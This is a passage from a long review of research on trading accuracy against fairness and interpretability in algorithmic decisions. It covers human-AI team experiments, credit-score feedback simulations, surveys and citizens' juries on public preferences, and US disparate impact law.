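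Fazelpour warns against reading too much into results like these. If one technique produces misleading explanations, that does not make understanding worthless. When people do badly without help, relying more heavily on a model can also improve their decisions overall, even if it is sometimes a mistake. The fake hotel reviews are an example. But if people would do best to follow the model every time, they should have the most accurate model available, so such cases give an institution no reason to sacrifice accuracy.

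Even a correct understanding of a system can make people less careful. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), 48 people wrote cover letters with a writing assistant that occasionally suggested ungrammatical text. The researchers told some of them how the system works and told others only what it does. The first group understood the assistant better and found it more usable, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. The result needs repeating because the study had so few participants.

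### Simple models in plain view

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested simple, transparent models in four experiments with 3,800 people hired online. Participants estimated the sale prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model, which used two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) for some participants and eight for others. Some could see how much each feature added to the price, while others saw only the prediction. Everyone saw the same predictions, so any difference in their estimates had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

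People who saw the two-feature model and its weights were best at guessing what it would predict. They did not follow their model more closely than people with the opaque eight-feature model followed theirs, although doing so would have helped. On ordinary apartments, participants did better with a model than without one, but worse than the model alone.

The first two experiments also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its estimate was much too high. People who could see the model's weights, including the one for bathrooms, corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

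The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and visible weights no longer made them worse at correcting it. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. The warning helped people correct the model, and among those who saw it, visible weights made no significant difference. A bank or hospital could add such a warning to an opaque model too.

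Transparency did help the researchers themselves. They knew which apartments would mislead the model because they could see how much weight it put on bathrooms. Caruana's team found the asthma pattern in a similar way, by reading a model before any hospital used it. Interpretability may therefore be more useful to experts who inspect a model in advance than to staff who consult it case by case.

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, recruited people closer to the decisions in question: 168 who worked in education for one study and 168 who worked in property for another. The models predicted which Portuguese students would fail their final year, or which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000. Each participant saw one interpretable model (a linear regression or a decision tree) and one opaque model (a random forest, with or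 without a chart of how each feature affected the prediction). Participants tried to predict each model's output for one student or house and to name the feature that most influenced its predictions overall.

Overall, participants did about as well with the opaque models as with the interpretable ones, and rated the interpretable ones more confusing. When they saw a decision tree, they often named the feature at the top as the most important, whether or not it was.

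This evidence is weaker than it may seem. Each person answered only one question of each kind about each model, so the study may have missed a real difference. Everyone saw how important each feature was to the model overall, so the opaque models were not completely opaque. The researchers also acknowledge that the second question confused people, because it showed them a single case but asked about the whole model.

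The comparison of accuracy needs similar care. Here are the scores of the best model of each type, along with those of the random forest that participants saw:

| Measure | Best opaque model | Random forest | Best interpretable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: all predictions correct | 89% | 87% | 88% |
| Students: precision in the top quarter | 77% | 70% | 77% |
| Houses: all predictions correct | 89% | 89% | 88% |
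| Houses: precision in the top quarter | 85% | 78% | 78% |

The only large gap in accuracy, 7 percentage points, involves XGBoost, an opaque model that participants never saw. So the study does not show that people understand the most accurate model as well as they understand simpler ones.

Bell et al. and Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al. seem to disagree about whether interpretable models are easier to predict, but the difference may come from how much information people had to take in. In the first two apartment experiments, people were worst at guessing the predictions of the transparent model with eight features, and their own price estimates were least accurate when they used it. The two-feature and eight-feature versions would both satisfy a law or policy that requires "an interpretable model".

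Institutions also depend on developers to explain a model well. Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, asked 194 participants in a graduate course to design explanations for a device that screens for diabetic eye disease. Most produced explanations that nurses and patients would have struggled to understand. Enforcing a written policy on explanations led participants to meet more of its requirements, but their explanations remained poorly suited to their readers.

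### When people respond to scores unevenly

People can also change how fair the final decisions are. Fazelpour cites five studies as evidence that the biases of models and people can add up or cancel out. In one, an online experiment, Green and Chen (2019) found that people responded differently to risk scores depending on the defendant's race. In another, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff who screen calls to a child welfare service were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, so they caught some errors that a fully automatic system would have acted on.

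A parity constraint on a risk score may not equalise the outcomes of the decisions judges make with it. Suppose a score wrongly flags 20 of every 100 harmless defendants in each of two groups, so the groups have equal false positive rates. If judges overrule 10 of those flags in group A but only 4 in group B, the court wrongly detains 10% of the harmless defendants in A and 16% in B. A developer who gave up accuracy to equalise the score's error rates would not have equalised the rates of wrongful detention. With a different pattern of overruling, a score with unequal error rates could lead to equal rates of wrongful detention. To find out which is happening, a court has to record its judges' decisions for each group as well as the model's predictions.

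### Whether giving up accuracy pays

None of these experiments compared the decisions of people given an accurate opaque model with those of people given a less accurate readable one. The assembly-line game varied the pattern of Marvin's mistakes. The apartment experiments kept the predictions the same, and the experiments with reviews changed only what people saw alongside the model's predictions. Bell and colleagues compared models, but they measured people's understanding rather than their decisions.

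It is therefore plausible, but mostly untested, that people could make better decisions with a less accurate model. People working with a model can outperform it, and they can learn where it fails if the pattern is simple. But if a hospital replaces a 90% accurate model with a readable one that is 86% accurate, its doctors have to make up more than 4 percentage points by catching additional mistakes before the change improves decisions. The apartment experiments give a reason to doubt that readability alone would help them do so. Equally accurate systems led to different results in the game, which is also a reason not to choose a model on accuracy alone.

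Most of the participants were also poor substitutes for doctors or judges. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, point out that researchers have mostly tested explanation methods in settings such as Mechanical Turk. People hired there usually have no relevant knowledge that the model lacks. A doctor may know that a patient has stopped taking his medication, even though the hospital's records do not show it, and could correct the model's prediction. Experiments with lay people may therefore understate what experts can add.

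Experiments can also make it too easy to learn where a model goes wrong. Participants in the assembly-line game and the review experiments learned after every decision whether they had been right. A loan officer would have far more trouble, because she may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays and never finds out whether the people she refused would have repaid. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports researchers' advice to test people and algorithms together and to include cases where the algorithm does badly, because inaccurate predictions were associated with bad decisions in their study.

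Joint accuracy also doesn't measure all the benefits of explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe a school that uses a model to find students who may not graduate. One student may be at risk because of bullying and another because she has no reliable transport, so they need different help. An explanation might help staff choose the right support even if it never changed which students they selected, but an experiment that counts only correct predictions would show no benefit.

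## Simulations and studies of effects after deployment

A bank's lending decisions change the people it will judge later. Repaying a loan usually raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting usually lowers it, so two banks that start with identical applicants but use different rules may have different applicants a few years later. A test on a fixed dataset misses this because it applies every rule to the same people. A rule that is less accurate than its rivals on the old records may do better than they do on the population it helps create, or it may do even worse. Most methods for measuring unfairness ignore such effects and assume a constant environment, according to *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey of research on them.

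### How approvals move credit scores

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, built a lending model that several later simulations extend. An applicant with score $x$ repays with probability $\rho(x)$. In their simulations, repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's score, defaulting takes away 150, and a refusal changes nothing. The expected change for an approved applicant is therefore

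$$\Delta(x)=75\,\rho(x)-150\,(1-\rho(x))=225\,\rho(x)-150,$$

which is positive if her chance of repaying is above two thirds.

The bank has a different break-even point. If it loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it needs a repayment chance of at least 80%. Applicants with chances between 67% and 80% would gain on average from loans that the bank doesn't want to make. A constraint that pushes the bank to lend to them raises their group's average score. If the constraint also pushes the bank to lend to people with chances below 67%, each of those loans lowers the average.

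Plotted against the share of the group that the bank approves, the average change in score rises to a peak and then falls. Liu and colleagues assume that the bank needs better odds than the borrower does, in which case a bank that only maximises profit never lowers a group's average score. A parity constraint that makes it lend more to the disadvantaged group can then have any of these effects:

- The group gains more than it would have without the constraint, if the extra lending is moderate.
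- It still gains, but less than it would have without the constraint, if the bank goes well past the peak.
- Its average score stays the same at one particular approval rate, and falls at any higher rate.

Overlending is also more likely when the disadvantaged group is small, because the bank's most profitable way to reach parity is then to leave its lending to the majority almost unchanged and lend far more to the minority. Requiring equal true positive rates can also harm the disadvantaged group through overlending. It can even reduce lending to that group, if the group is so unequal internally that the bank already approves a larger share of its good payers than of the majority's.

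The earlier loan example shows how much the results depend on the applicants' real chances. The table applies the same score changes to that example and gives the average change over all 100 applicants in each group. The last column uses the earlier assumption that the 15 applicants in group B with a recorded chance of 0.4 really have a chance of 0.8.

| Rule | Approved (A / B) | Group A | Group B, records correct | Group B, records wrong |
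|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 60 / 30 | +18.0 | +9.0 | +9.0 |
| Equal shares, 90 loans | 45 / 45 | +13.5 | 0.0 | +13.5 |
| Equal shares, 120 loans | 60 / 60 | +18.0 | −12.4 | +1.1 |

If the records are correct, parity eliminates group B's gain or turns it into a loss, and the gap between the groups widens. The bank then gives up accuracy for a constraint that leaves the disadvantaged group worse off. If the records understate group B's chances, equal shares of 90 loans raise its average score by more than the single threshold does. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that parity constraints help in a wider range of cases when a bank underestimates a group's scores.

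They also ran the model on American credit scores from 2003, using data on how often Black and white borrowers at each score had repaid. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, selection parity lowered the average score of Black applicants. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, selection parity did not lower it, presumably because a bank with more to lose lends less to everyone. Equal true positive rates did not lower the average in either case. So the same constraint can help or harm the same population depending on the bank's profit margin, which a test of accuracy does not measure.

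### More than one round of lending

Liu and colleagues followed a single round of decisions. D'Amour and colleagues ran the lending model over many rounds in *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020), using software that their co-author Srinivasan describes in the blog post *ML-fairness-gym* (2020). They found that a bank can equalise true positive rates in every round without equalising them over the whole period. Suppose a bank approves 50% of the good payers in both groups in its first year and 80% in its second. If group A has 50 good payers in the first year and 150 in the second, the bank approves 72.5% of them overall. If group B has 150 and then 50, the bank approves 57.5%, and an auditor who checked each year separately would miss the difference.

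According to Fazelpour, D'Amour and colleagues think that when extra lending to a disadvantaged group widens the gap in credit scores, whether the lending is good on balance depends on one's values. This is a kind of value conflict between access to credit now and creditworthiness later, but a curve of accuracy against parity does not show it.

In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) test more directly than earlier work whether a measured trade-off lasts. They take the rules on a Pareto frontier drawn from old data, let each rule change applicants' scores for one round, and compare the rules again on the populations they produced. In some cases, a fairer rule then does better than a less fair one on one measure and at least as well on the other.

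Suppose a bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default, so it breaks even on average when it lends to an applicant whose chance of repaying is five sixths. If she repays and her chance rises to 0.9, her next loan is worth 0.4 to the bank on average. If she defaults, the bank can refuse her next time and lose nothing more. If it had refused her at the start, her next loan would still be worth nothing on average, so the bank can expect to gain by making the first loan.

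Valdrighi and colleagues tested this on the 2003 credit scores with the same profits and losses. They first counted a rule as fairer if it lowered the refusal rate of the group the bank refused more often. With no weight on fairness, the bank's cut-off for Black applicants was about 655. When repaying a loan added 37.5 points to a score, any rule that gave fairness less weight than the rule with a cut-off of about 620 was a poor choice, because some fairer rule was better on one measure and no worse on the other. This cut-off fell to about 580 when repayment added 75 points, and to about 550 when it added 150.

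The result was different when they measured fairness by the gap in refusal rates, as selection parity does. The bank could then improve its fairness score by refusing more white applicants, and at one point it raised their cut-off from about 600 to 700. Since most applicants were white, refusing more of them cost the bank more than it gained from lending to more Black applicants, and its later losses were lowest when it gave fairness no weight.

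The favourable result calls for caution for two reasons. The comparison leaves out what the fairer rule cost the bank in the first round, before the scores changed. The fairness measure also counts refusals, so it can improve while borrowers' scores fall.

Measured accuracy can mislead in the same way. In another simulation, scores could never rise, and a default lowered them by 150 points. Giving fairness a little more weight made the bank's later decisions more accurate, because borrowers who had defaulted were easy to classify as bad risks. Accuracy and the fairness measure both improved while Black applicants became less likely to repay. The bank's results did not improve when measured by profits and losses on its loans instead of accuracy. A trade-off between accuracy and fairness can therefore disappear after deployment because borrowers have become worse off.

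### When a more accurate update makes decisions worse

Staff who work with a model also adapt to it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor whose system predicts readmissions with 95% accuracy. After a year she has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a system that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, and she accepts its errors because she has no reason to expect them.

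They tested this with the assembly-line game in which workers learn when to trust a system called Marvin. Halfway through 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For some workers the update only removed mistakes, and their scores rose. For others it also introduced mistakes where Marvin had been reliable, and they scored lower than workers whose Marvin had stayed at 80%.

To measure the problem, the researchers define a compatibility score:

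$$C=\frac{\text{cases that both models get right}}{\text{cases that the old model gets right}}.$$

Suppose that, out of 100 cases, the old model gets 80 right, the new model gets 85 right, and both get 70 right. The new model has fixed 15 mistakes and introduced 10, and its compatibility score is 87.5%.

Ordinary retraining does not protect compatibility. The researchers trained models on 200 records and again on 5,000, using data on reoffending, credit and deaths in hospital. The new models were better in every comparison, but their compatibility scores ranged from 40% to 76%. (Few institutions would deploy a model trained on 200 records, so these updates were unusually drastic.)

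The proposed remedy is a penalty on new mistakes. If $L$ is the usual loss on a training case, the developer minimises

$$L+\lambda\cdot\mathbf{1}\{\text{the old model was right}\}\cdot L.$$

With $\lambda$ at 1, an error counts twice as much if the old model had got that case right. Increasing $\lambda$ at first made the new model noticeably more compatible while hardly lowering its AUC, but pushing compatibility close to its maximum lowered AUC much more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) fits the penalty to each user's history, which improved the trade-off by about 4% for some users and 60% for others.

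The game showed that a more accurate model can lower joint performance, but nobody played it with a model trained under the penalty. The harm may be temporary, since workers' scores levelled off again once they had learned the new pattern. Hospitals therefore have a stronger reason to accept slightly lower accuracy if they update their model every month than if they update it once a decade and could simply retrain their staff.

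Fazelpour treats compatibility as a form of interpretability, because the new model stays consistent with what its users have learned about the old one. This stretches the usual meaning of interpretability, since a compatible update can still be a neural network that nobody can read. These results therefore support giving up some accuracy for predictability, but they provide little evidence about simple models.

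### How far the research on teams carries over

Fazelpour's other example of a trade-off that changes sign is the finding that moving towards equal representation can hurt very homogeneous teams but help more diverse ones. The explanation is that changing who is on a team changes how people work together, so that the team draws out more of its members' different knowledge and perspectives.

The analogy works best for hiring, where the people an employer selects go on to work together. A model that predicts each applicant's individual performance would miss any benefit that comes from how they work together, and a parity constraint might lower the model's accuracy while improving the team. The analogy may also apply to a college that admits students who learn from each other. It is much weaker for loans, bail or dialysis, where the people selected do not work together. Even in hiring, an employer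 with a homogeneous workforce may have to accept a period of worse performance before seeing any improvement, and the research does not show that every such employer will get past that period.

### What the simulations assume

All the lending results depend on assumptions about how people respond. Liu and colleagues assume that a refusal leaves a score unchanged, while Valdrighi and colleagues subtract 50 points for a refusal in most of their simulations. Both studies follow a single round. Other researchers let people decide whether to apply. In *Simulating Eutopia* (2026), a group's application rate depends on the decisions it has seen the lender make. Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues, in *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, simulate applicants who may drop out after repeated unjust refusals. A bank could then lose good customers whom a fixed dataset would count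 as available.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) simulates a lender that, like real lenders, never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It finds that methods based on fairness at a single moment do not secure fairness in the long term. The method it proposes was as fair as one given the missing outcomes, but the simulation had only ten possible credit scores.

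The choice of algorithm also matters outside lending. In the Baltimore simulations in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), fairness changed over time at different speeds under different algorithms. An algorithm based on long-term crime patterns had the slowest change in 75% of scenarios when the researchers compared neighbourhoods, but in only 37.5% to 50% when they compared racial groups.

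Two simulations can disagree because they make different assumptions, even if neither contains a mistake. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* argues that researchers build their models ad hoc, which makes it hard to compare their assumptions or to see what drives a feedback loop. It proposes classifying the loops by what a decision affects, such as who appears in the data, what their records contain or how the model is retrained. This would make it easier to find where simulations differ, but only observation can show which of their assumed responses are realistic.

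Observations of effects after deployment are scarce. One reason, according to *Simulating Eutopia*, is that measuring long-term harm would require a lender to use rules it expects to fail, which would be unethical and could break fair-lending regulations. Amsterdam's pilot revealed biases that earlier tests had missed, but the city stopped it too soon to learn how the model would have changed the people it assessed.

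Data on existing borrowers can at least test some of the assumptions. Liu and colleagues assume in their theorems, though not in their simulation, that people with the same score are equally likely to repay. *The Determinants of Credit Access in the United States* finds that among people with a score of 650, Black borrowers are 30% more likely than white borrowers to fall behind on a loan. Income and wealth explain little of the difference, which appears soon after people first get credit in their early twenties. The study concludes that narrowing the gap in access to credit requires dealing with the causes of the gap in repayment. It does not track what happens after a lender adopts a parity constraint. But lenders change their cut-offs for ordinary business reasons, and comparing the later scores of applicants just above and just below an old cut-off could show how much a loan helps or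 harms the people a constraint would affect.

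## What surveys and citizens' juries say about the trade-offs

If a fairer or more understandable model makes less accurate decisions, someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up. Researchers have asked the public what it would choose. Some made participants choose between accuracy and either fairness or interpretability. Others ran conjoint experiments, in which people choose between systems whose features vary at random, and worked out from the choices how much each feature mattered. The answers depend heavily on the method and wording.

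### Accuracy against fairness

Bosri and colleagues gave each of 777 Americans one of four scenarios, in which an organisation uses AI to help set insurance premiums, hire an engineer, decide prison sentences or set mortgage rates. Of these participants, 392 had to choose between accuracy and fairness. In the insurance scenario, the AI offered brunettes lower premiums than other people, even brunettes with a high risk of heart disease. The developer could correct this, but the AI would then overcharge some low-risk applicants. The questionnaire stated that it was "impossible" to stop favouring brunettes completely and still get those applicants' premiums right.

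| Option | Insurance | Hiring | Sentencing | Mortgages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong bias, otherwise correct results | 45% | 37% | 45% | 43% |
| Moderate bias, slightly incorrect results | 33% | 31% | 35% | 32% |
| Slight bias, moderately incorrect results | 11% | 13% | 9% | 8% |
| No bias, highly incorrect results | 10% | 18% | 10% | 16% |

Most people chose one of the first two options in every scenario, from 68% in hiring to 80% in sentencing. The differences between scenarios could be due to chance. Context mattered more when participants chose between fairness and privacy. When removing the bias might reveal sensitive information about applicants, 76% put fairness first in hiring, but 60% put privacy first for mortgages. The sensitive information in the hiring scenario was a criminal record, which some participants thought an employer should know about.

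The researchers offered a neutral option in a pilot but removed it from the final version, so participants could not say they had no preference. They also could not choose a human decision-maker, although in the hiring scenario 76% had just rated assessment by employees as acceptable, compared with 44% for the AI. The options described errors in words rather than numbers, so one person might have taken "highly incorrect" to mean wrong for a tenth of applicants and another to mean wrong for half.

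Participants' written reasons suggest that some considered any incorrect result unfair to the person who received it, so they did not think they were choosing accuracy over fairness. One wrote that removing bias "would be a greater injustice" if doing so caused widespread errors. Others saw bias as a kind of inaccuracy, and the scenario supports that reading, since an AI that gives high-risk brunettes low premiums is making mistakes about them. Participants who voted for the "accurate" option may therefore have been choosing what they thought was fairest overall. Some also thought that favouring one group was less harmful than penalising another, although the two can have the same effect.

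Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, got a different result when they named real groups and gave figures. They put 12 choices between algorithms for lending, insurance and health care to 1,975 American adults. For example, one algorithm might be right 90% of the time but 20% more likely to misclassify women than men, while a fairer one would be right 80% of the time. Respondents picked the fairer algorithm 53.5% of the time. They picked it much less often as its accuracy fell further behind, and more often when the other algorithm produced larger disparities. Democrats tended to favour the fairer algorithm and Republicans the more accurate one.

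These participants were not choosing purely between accuracy and fairness either, because the names of both options appealed to an idea of fairness. The researchers called the more accurate one the "Equal Treatment Algorithm" and the other the "Equal Impact Algorithm". Someone who chose the first may have cared more about applying the same rule to everybody than about accuracy.

In *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, Bansak and Paulson (2024) asked about 9,000 Americans to compare pairs of decision-makers, human or algorithmic, who decided on pretrial release or loans. Each decision-maker had a crime or default rate and separate false positive rates for white people and minorities. The study avoided telling people that accuracy and fairness conflict. The figures varied independently, so one decision-maker could be better than the other on all of them.

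The gap between the two false positive rates mattered least to respondents. In the pretrial scenario, they valued closing a 20-point gap about as much as lowering both rates by 3 points. One reason may be that they had to work out the gap themselves, although the researchers had explained why it mattered. Respondents also gave more weight to wrongful detentions of minority defendants than to those of white defendants, which may reflect a concern for fairness.

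The estimates imply that people would reject levelling down. Suppose a court wrongly detains minority defendants at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white defendants. Respondents would be about 8 points less likely to choose that court if it closed the gap by wrongly detaining more white defendants, but about 20 points more likely to choose it if it did so by wrongly detaining fewer minority defendants.

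### Which kind of fairness people recognise

In each of these surveys, the researchers decided what counted as fair. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, tested which formal criterion best matches people's own judgements. They recruited 100 people online for a scenario about predicting crime and 100 for one about skin cancer. Each question showed ten people's race, gender and true outcomes, along with the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms. Participants said which algorithm was more discriminatory. After at most 20 questions, the researchers could usually tell which of four criteria best fitted a person's answers.

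The answers of 80% of participants in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario matched selection parity, which here means equal shares of positive predictions. The researchers had expected people to care about error rates in the crime scenario and equal accuracy in the cancer scenario.

This is some evidence that selection parity matches what people mean by fairness, which critics of parity constraints doubt. But selection parity is the easiest of the four criteria to apply, because participants can compare the predictions and ignore the true outcomes. When the researchers showed smaller groups of 20 the calculated disparities under every criterion, the answers of 17 of 20 people still matched selection parity for crime, but only 9 of 20 did for skin cancer. Because both algorithms were always equally accurate, the answers don't show whether anyone would give up accuracy for parity.

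Srivastava and colleagues asked about that separately, using three imaginary algorithms:

| Algorithm | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 89% | 99% | 94% |
| Second | 90% | 92% | 91% |
| Third | 86% | 86% | 86% |

Participants gave more weight to overall accuracy when the predictions concerned skin cancer or jail time than when they concerned flu symptoms or bail. But the third of the three algorithms achieves equality between women and men only by being worse for both than either of the others. People who rejected it may have cared a great deal about fairness and not considered this a fair outcome.

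### Accuracy against explanation

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In one, 261 Americans rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how important it was to be able to explain AI systems that were 60% to 90% accurate. The average rating was at least 3.7 at every level of accuracy.

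In two later studies, with 112 and 1,344 people, participants placed a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one with the opposite properties. On average they favoured accuracy. They favoured it more when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce, although other participants had rated explanations as *more* important under those same conditions. Both effects were tiny in the larger study. The overall preference was also modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so people's answers varied widely.

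The ends of the slider also make the result hard to apply. No hospital would use a model that was "not at all accurate", however explainable it was. In the benchmarks described earlier, an interpretable model often came within 2 percentage points of a strong opaque one, and a person who leaned towards accuracy on the slider might still accept a loss of that size. Nussberger and colleagues add that their definition of accuracy emphasised making fewer mistakes, which may have made accuracy more attractive.

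A citizens' jury gives people more time and information. Organisers choose a small group that resembles the wider population, and its members hear expert witnesses and deliberate before they vote. In 2019, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, studied two such juries, in Manchester and Coventry, each with 18 members who met for five days. The jurors considered three systems in four settings and voted for the one they thought should be used:

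| System | Stroke diagnosis | Kidney transplants | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation, less accurate than human experts | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Partial explanation, as accurate as experts | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| No explanation, more accurate than experts | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

In the medical settings, jurors said accuracy would save lives and waste fewer kidneys. One compared being matched with a kidney to winning the lottery, where all you need to know is that you have won. In recruitment, they thought accuracy mattered less because there may not be one best person for the job, and that feedback could help rejected applicants do better next time. In criminal justice, they wanted explanations so that people could challenge biased decisions and offenders could learn what to change.

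Some jurors gave doubts about the accuracy figures as reasons for their choices. One wrote of the criminal justice system that "accuracy is less important because the data [are] so subjective anyway". This juror may have doubted that the system rated most accurate would make correct decisions, and was not necessarily ranking explanation above them.

The choice of witnesses may partly explain the contrast between medicine and the other settings. For the medical scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. For the others, they heard from people who might use the systems, such as recruitment staff, but not from rejected applicants or defendants.

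Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked the people whom such systems judge. In a conjoint experiment, 1,919 American job seekers made eight choices between hiring systems. The table shows how much each change raised the chance that they would choose a system:

| Change to the system | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|
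| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 |
| A human makes the final decision, instead of AI alone | 27.2 |
| A rejected applicant can get a human review | 15.6 |
| The applicant gets a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body checks for bias | 6.8 |

Job seekers valued explanations and human reviews about as much when the system made few errors as when it made many. Wang and colleagues take this to suggest that people value such procedures partly for their own sake, not only for correcting mistakes. The evidence is only suggestive, because even the best system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants and participants did not know how well the reviews worked.

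These features also varied independently of the error rate, so nobody had to give up accuracy to get them. An employer would not necessarily have to either, because it can offer human reviews of rejections while using the most accurate opaque model it can find. Job seekers valued these reviews at least as much as an explanation.

### Brief answers and deliberation

The jury and survey results seem to conflict on high-stakes decisions. Nussberger and colleagues found that higher stakes pushed people towards accuracy, but only 8 of 36 jurors chose the most accurate system for criminal justice, where the stakes are high. The jurors did not vote on the systems before deliberating, so nobody knows whether deliberation made them value explanations more. The slider studies also did not include criminal justice. When Nussberger's team asked only how important explanations were for each application,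 participants rated reviewing parole among the highest.

The Coventry and Manchester juries saw the same materials and presentations but gave different answers on recruitment after deliberating. In Coventry, 14 of the 18 jurors chose the middle system, while those in Manchester split evenly between all three. With groups this small, a few persuasive members could account for the difference. The juries' main advantage over a brief survey may be the reasons jurors gave, such as their doubt about subjective data, which a position on a slider cannot convey.

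Most of these participants were American or British. *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021) surveyed people in Denmark, and *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* adapted that questionnaire for Singapore. Both surveys cover only health care, so they cannot show whether people outside the US and Britain also treat medicine differently from criminal justice.

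### What stated preferences can settle

Jurors voted 31 to 5 for an unexplained stroke diagnosis, but the organisers did not offer them an equally accurate diagnosis with an explanation, and five days of evidence could not make up for that omission. Van der Veer and colleagues say that they assumed a trade-off and picked accuracy levels that would give jurors clear choices. They acknowledge that simple models are sometimes about as accurate as complex ones in health care, in which case there is no trade-off.

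*Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) uses a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to argue that any trade-off between accuracy and fairness must amount to a weighted sum of their scores. Surveys of people's preferences could supply the weights. In the earlier loan example, the bank could use a rule that is 73.75% accurate with a 30-point gap in approval rates, or one that is 69.25% accurate with no gap. Someone who thinks narrowing the gap by 1 point is worth more than 0.15 points of accuracy should prefer the second rule.

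But once the bank collected rent records, it could close the gap and be 76.75% accurate, more than under either of those rules. Even if a survey that offered only the first two rules measured everyone's weights perfectly, its results would not show whether the bank had to choose between them. That depends on what data the bank can get and what models it can build, and the public has no special knowledge of either.

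People's preferences also don't determine what is fair. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) criticises researchers who survey people's reactions to fairness criteria for implicitly assuming that people are good judges of fairness, whose views can serve as a "ground truth". A majority may approve of an unjust rule, especially if the rule burdens other people. Surveys are better evidence of whether a formal criterion matches what people mean when they call a decision fair.

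Even when the conflict is real, an average can hide the views of the people most affected. *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) reports a British survey of 739 people, 47% of them welfare claimants, about using AI to decide claims faster but less accurately. On average, respondents would accept a 5-point loss of accuracy to get a decision one week sooner, but claimants were more reluctant than others to let AI decide. Claimants predicted other people's answers well, but non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to let AI decide, so a government that relied on non-claimants' predictions would overestimate it too.

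## How discrimination law weighs accuracy against disparity

American courts were ruling on tests that predict well but select groups unequally long before computer scientists wrote about trade-offs. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer could violate the Civil Rights Act without intending to discriminate. The company had required applicants to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black applicants disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. Lawyers call this *disparate impact*, where a rule is neutral on its face but falls more heavily on one group. *Disparate treatment* means intentionally treating people differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic.

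### The three steps of a disparate impact case

The procedure is broadly similar for jobs, housing and credit, as Black, Koepke and colleagues explain in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024):

1. **Disparity.** The plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes a disparity, usually a gap in selection rates.
2. **Business necessity.** The defendant justifies the practice. An employer has to show that it is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
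3. **Less discriminatory alternative.** The plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice would serve the same purpose with less disparity.

Defendants normally raise accuracy at the second step. A bank that approves 60% of one group and 30% of another will argue that its model predicts who repays. Lawyers disagree about how much it has to prove. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion on employment law, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argues that a practice need only be "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Almost any model that predicts better than chance would pass that test, so most cases would depend on whether a less discriminatory alternative exists.

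The opinion also requires the alternative to be "equally effective". On that reading, a court never has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a fairer model. If the fairer model is less accurate, the defendant wins, and if it is equally accurate, choosing it loses no accuracy. Black and colleagues read the precedents differently and find some authority for alternatives that impose extra costs on the defendant.

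### What an accuracy figure can prove

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2018) argues that algorithms could make discrimination easier to prove. It is hard to find out why a manager rejected someone, and the manager may not know. But the designers of an algorithm have to specify what it predicts and which data it learns from, and an investigator with access can rerun it under a different rule. A court could then see how much predicted performance an employer would lose by hiring more equally. The argument depends on the law requiring firms to keep the necessary records and let others examine them.

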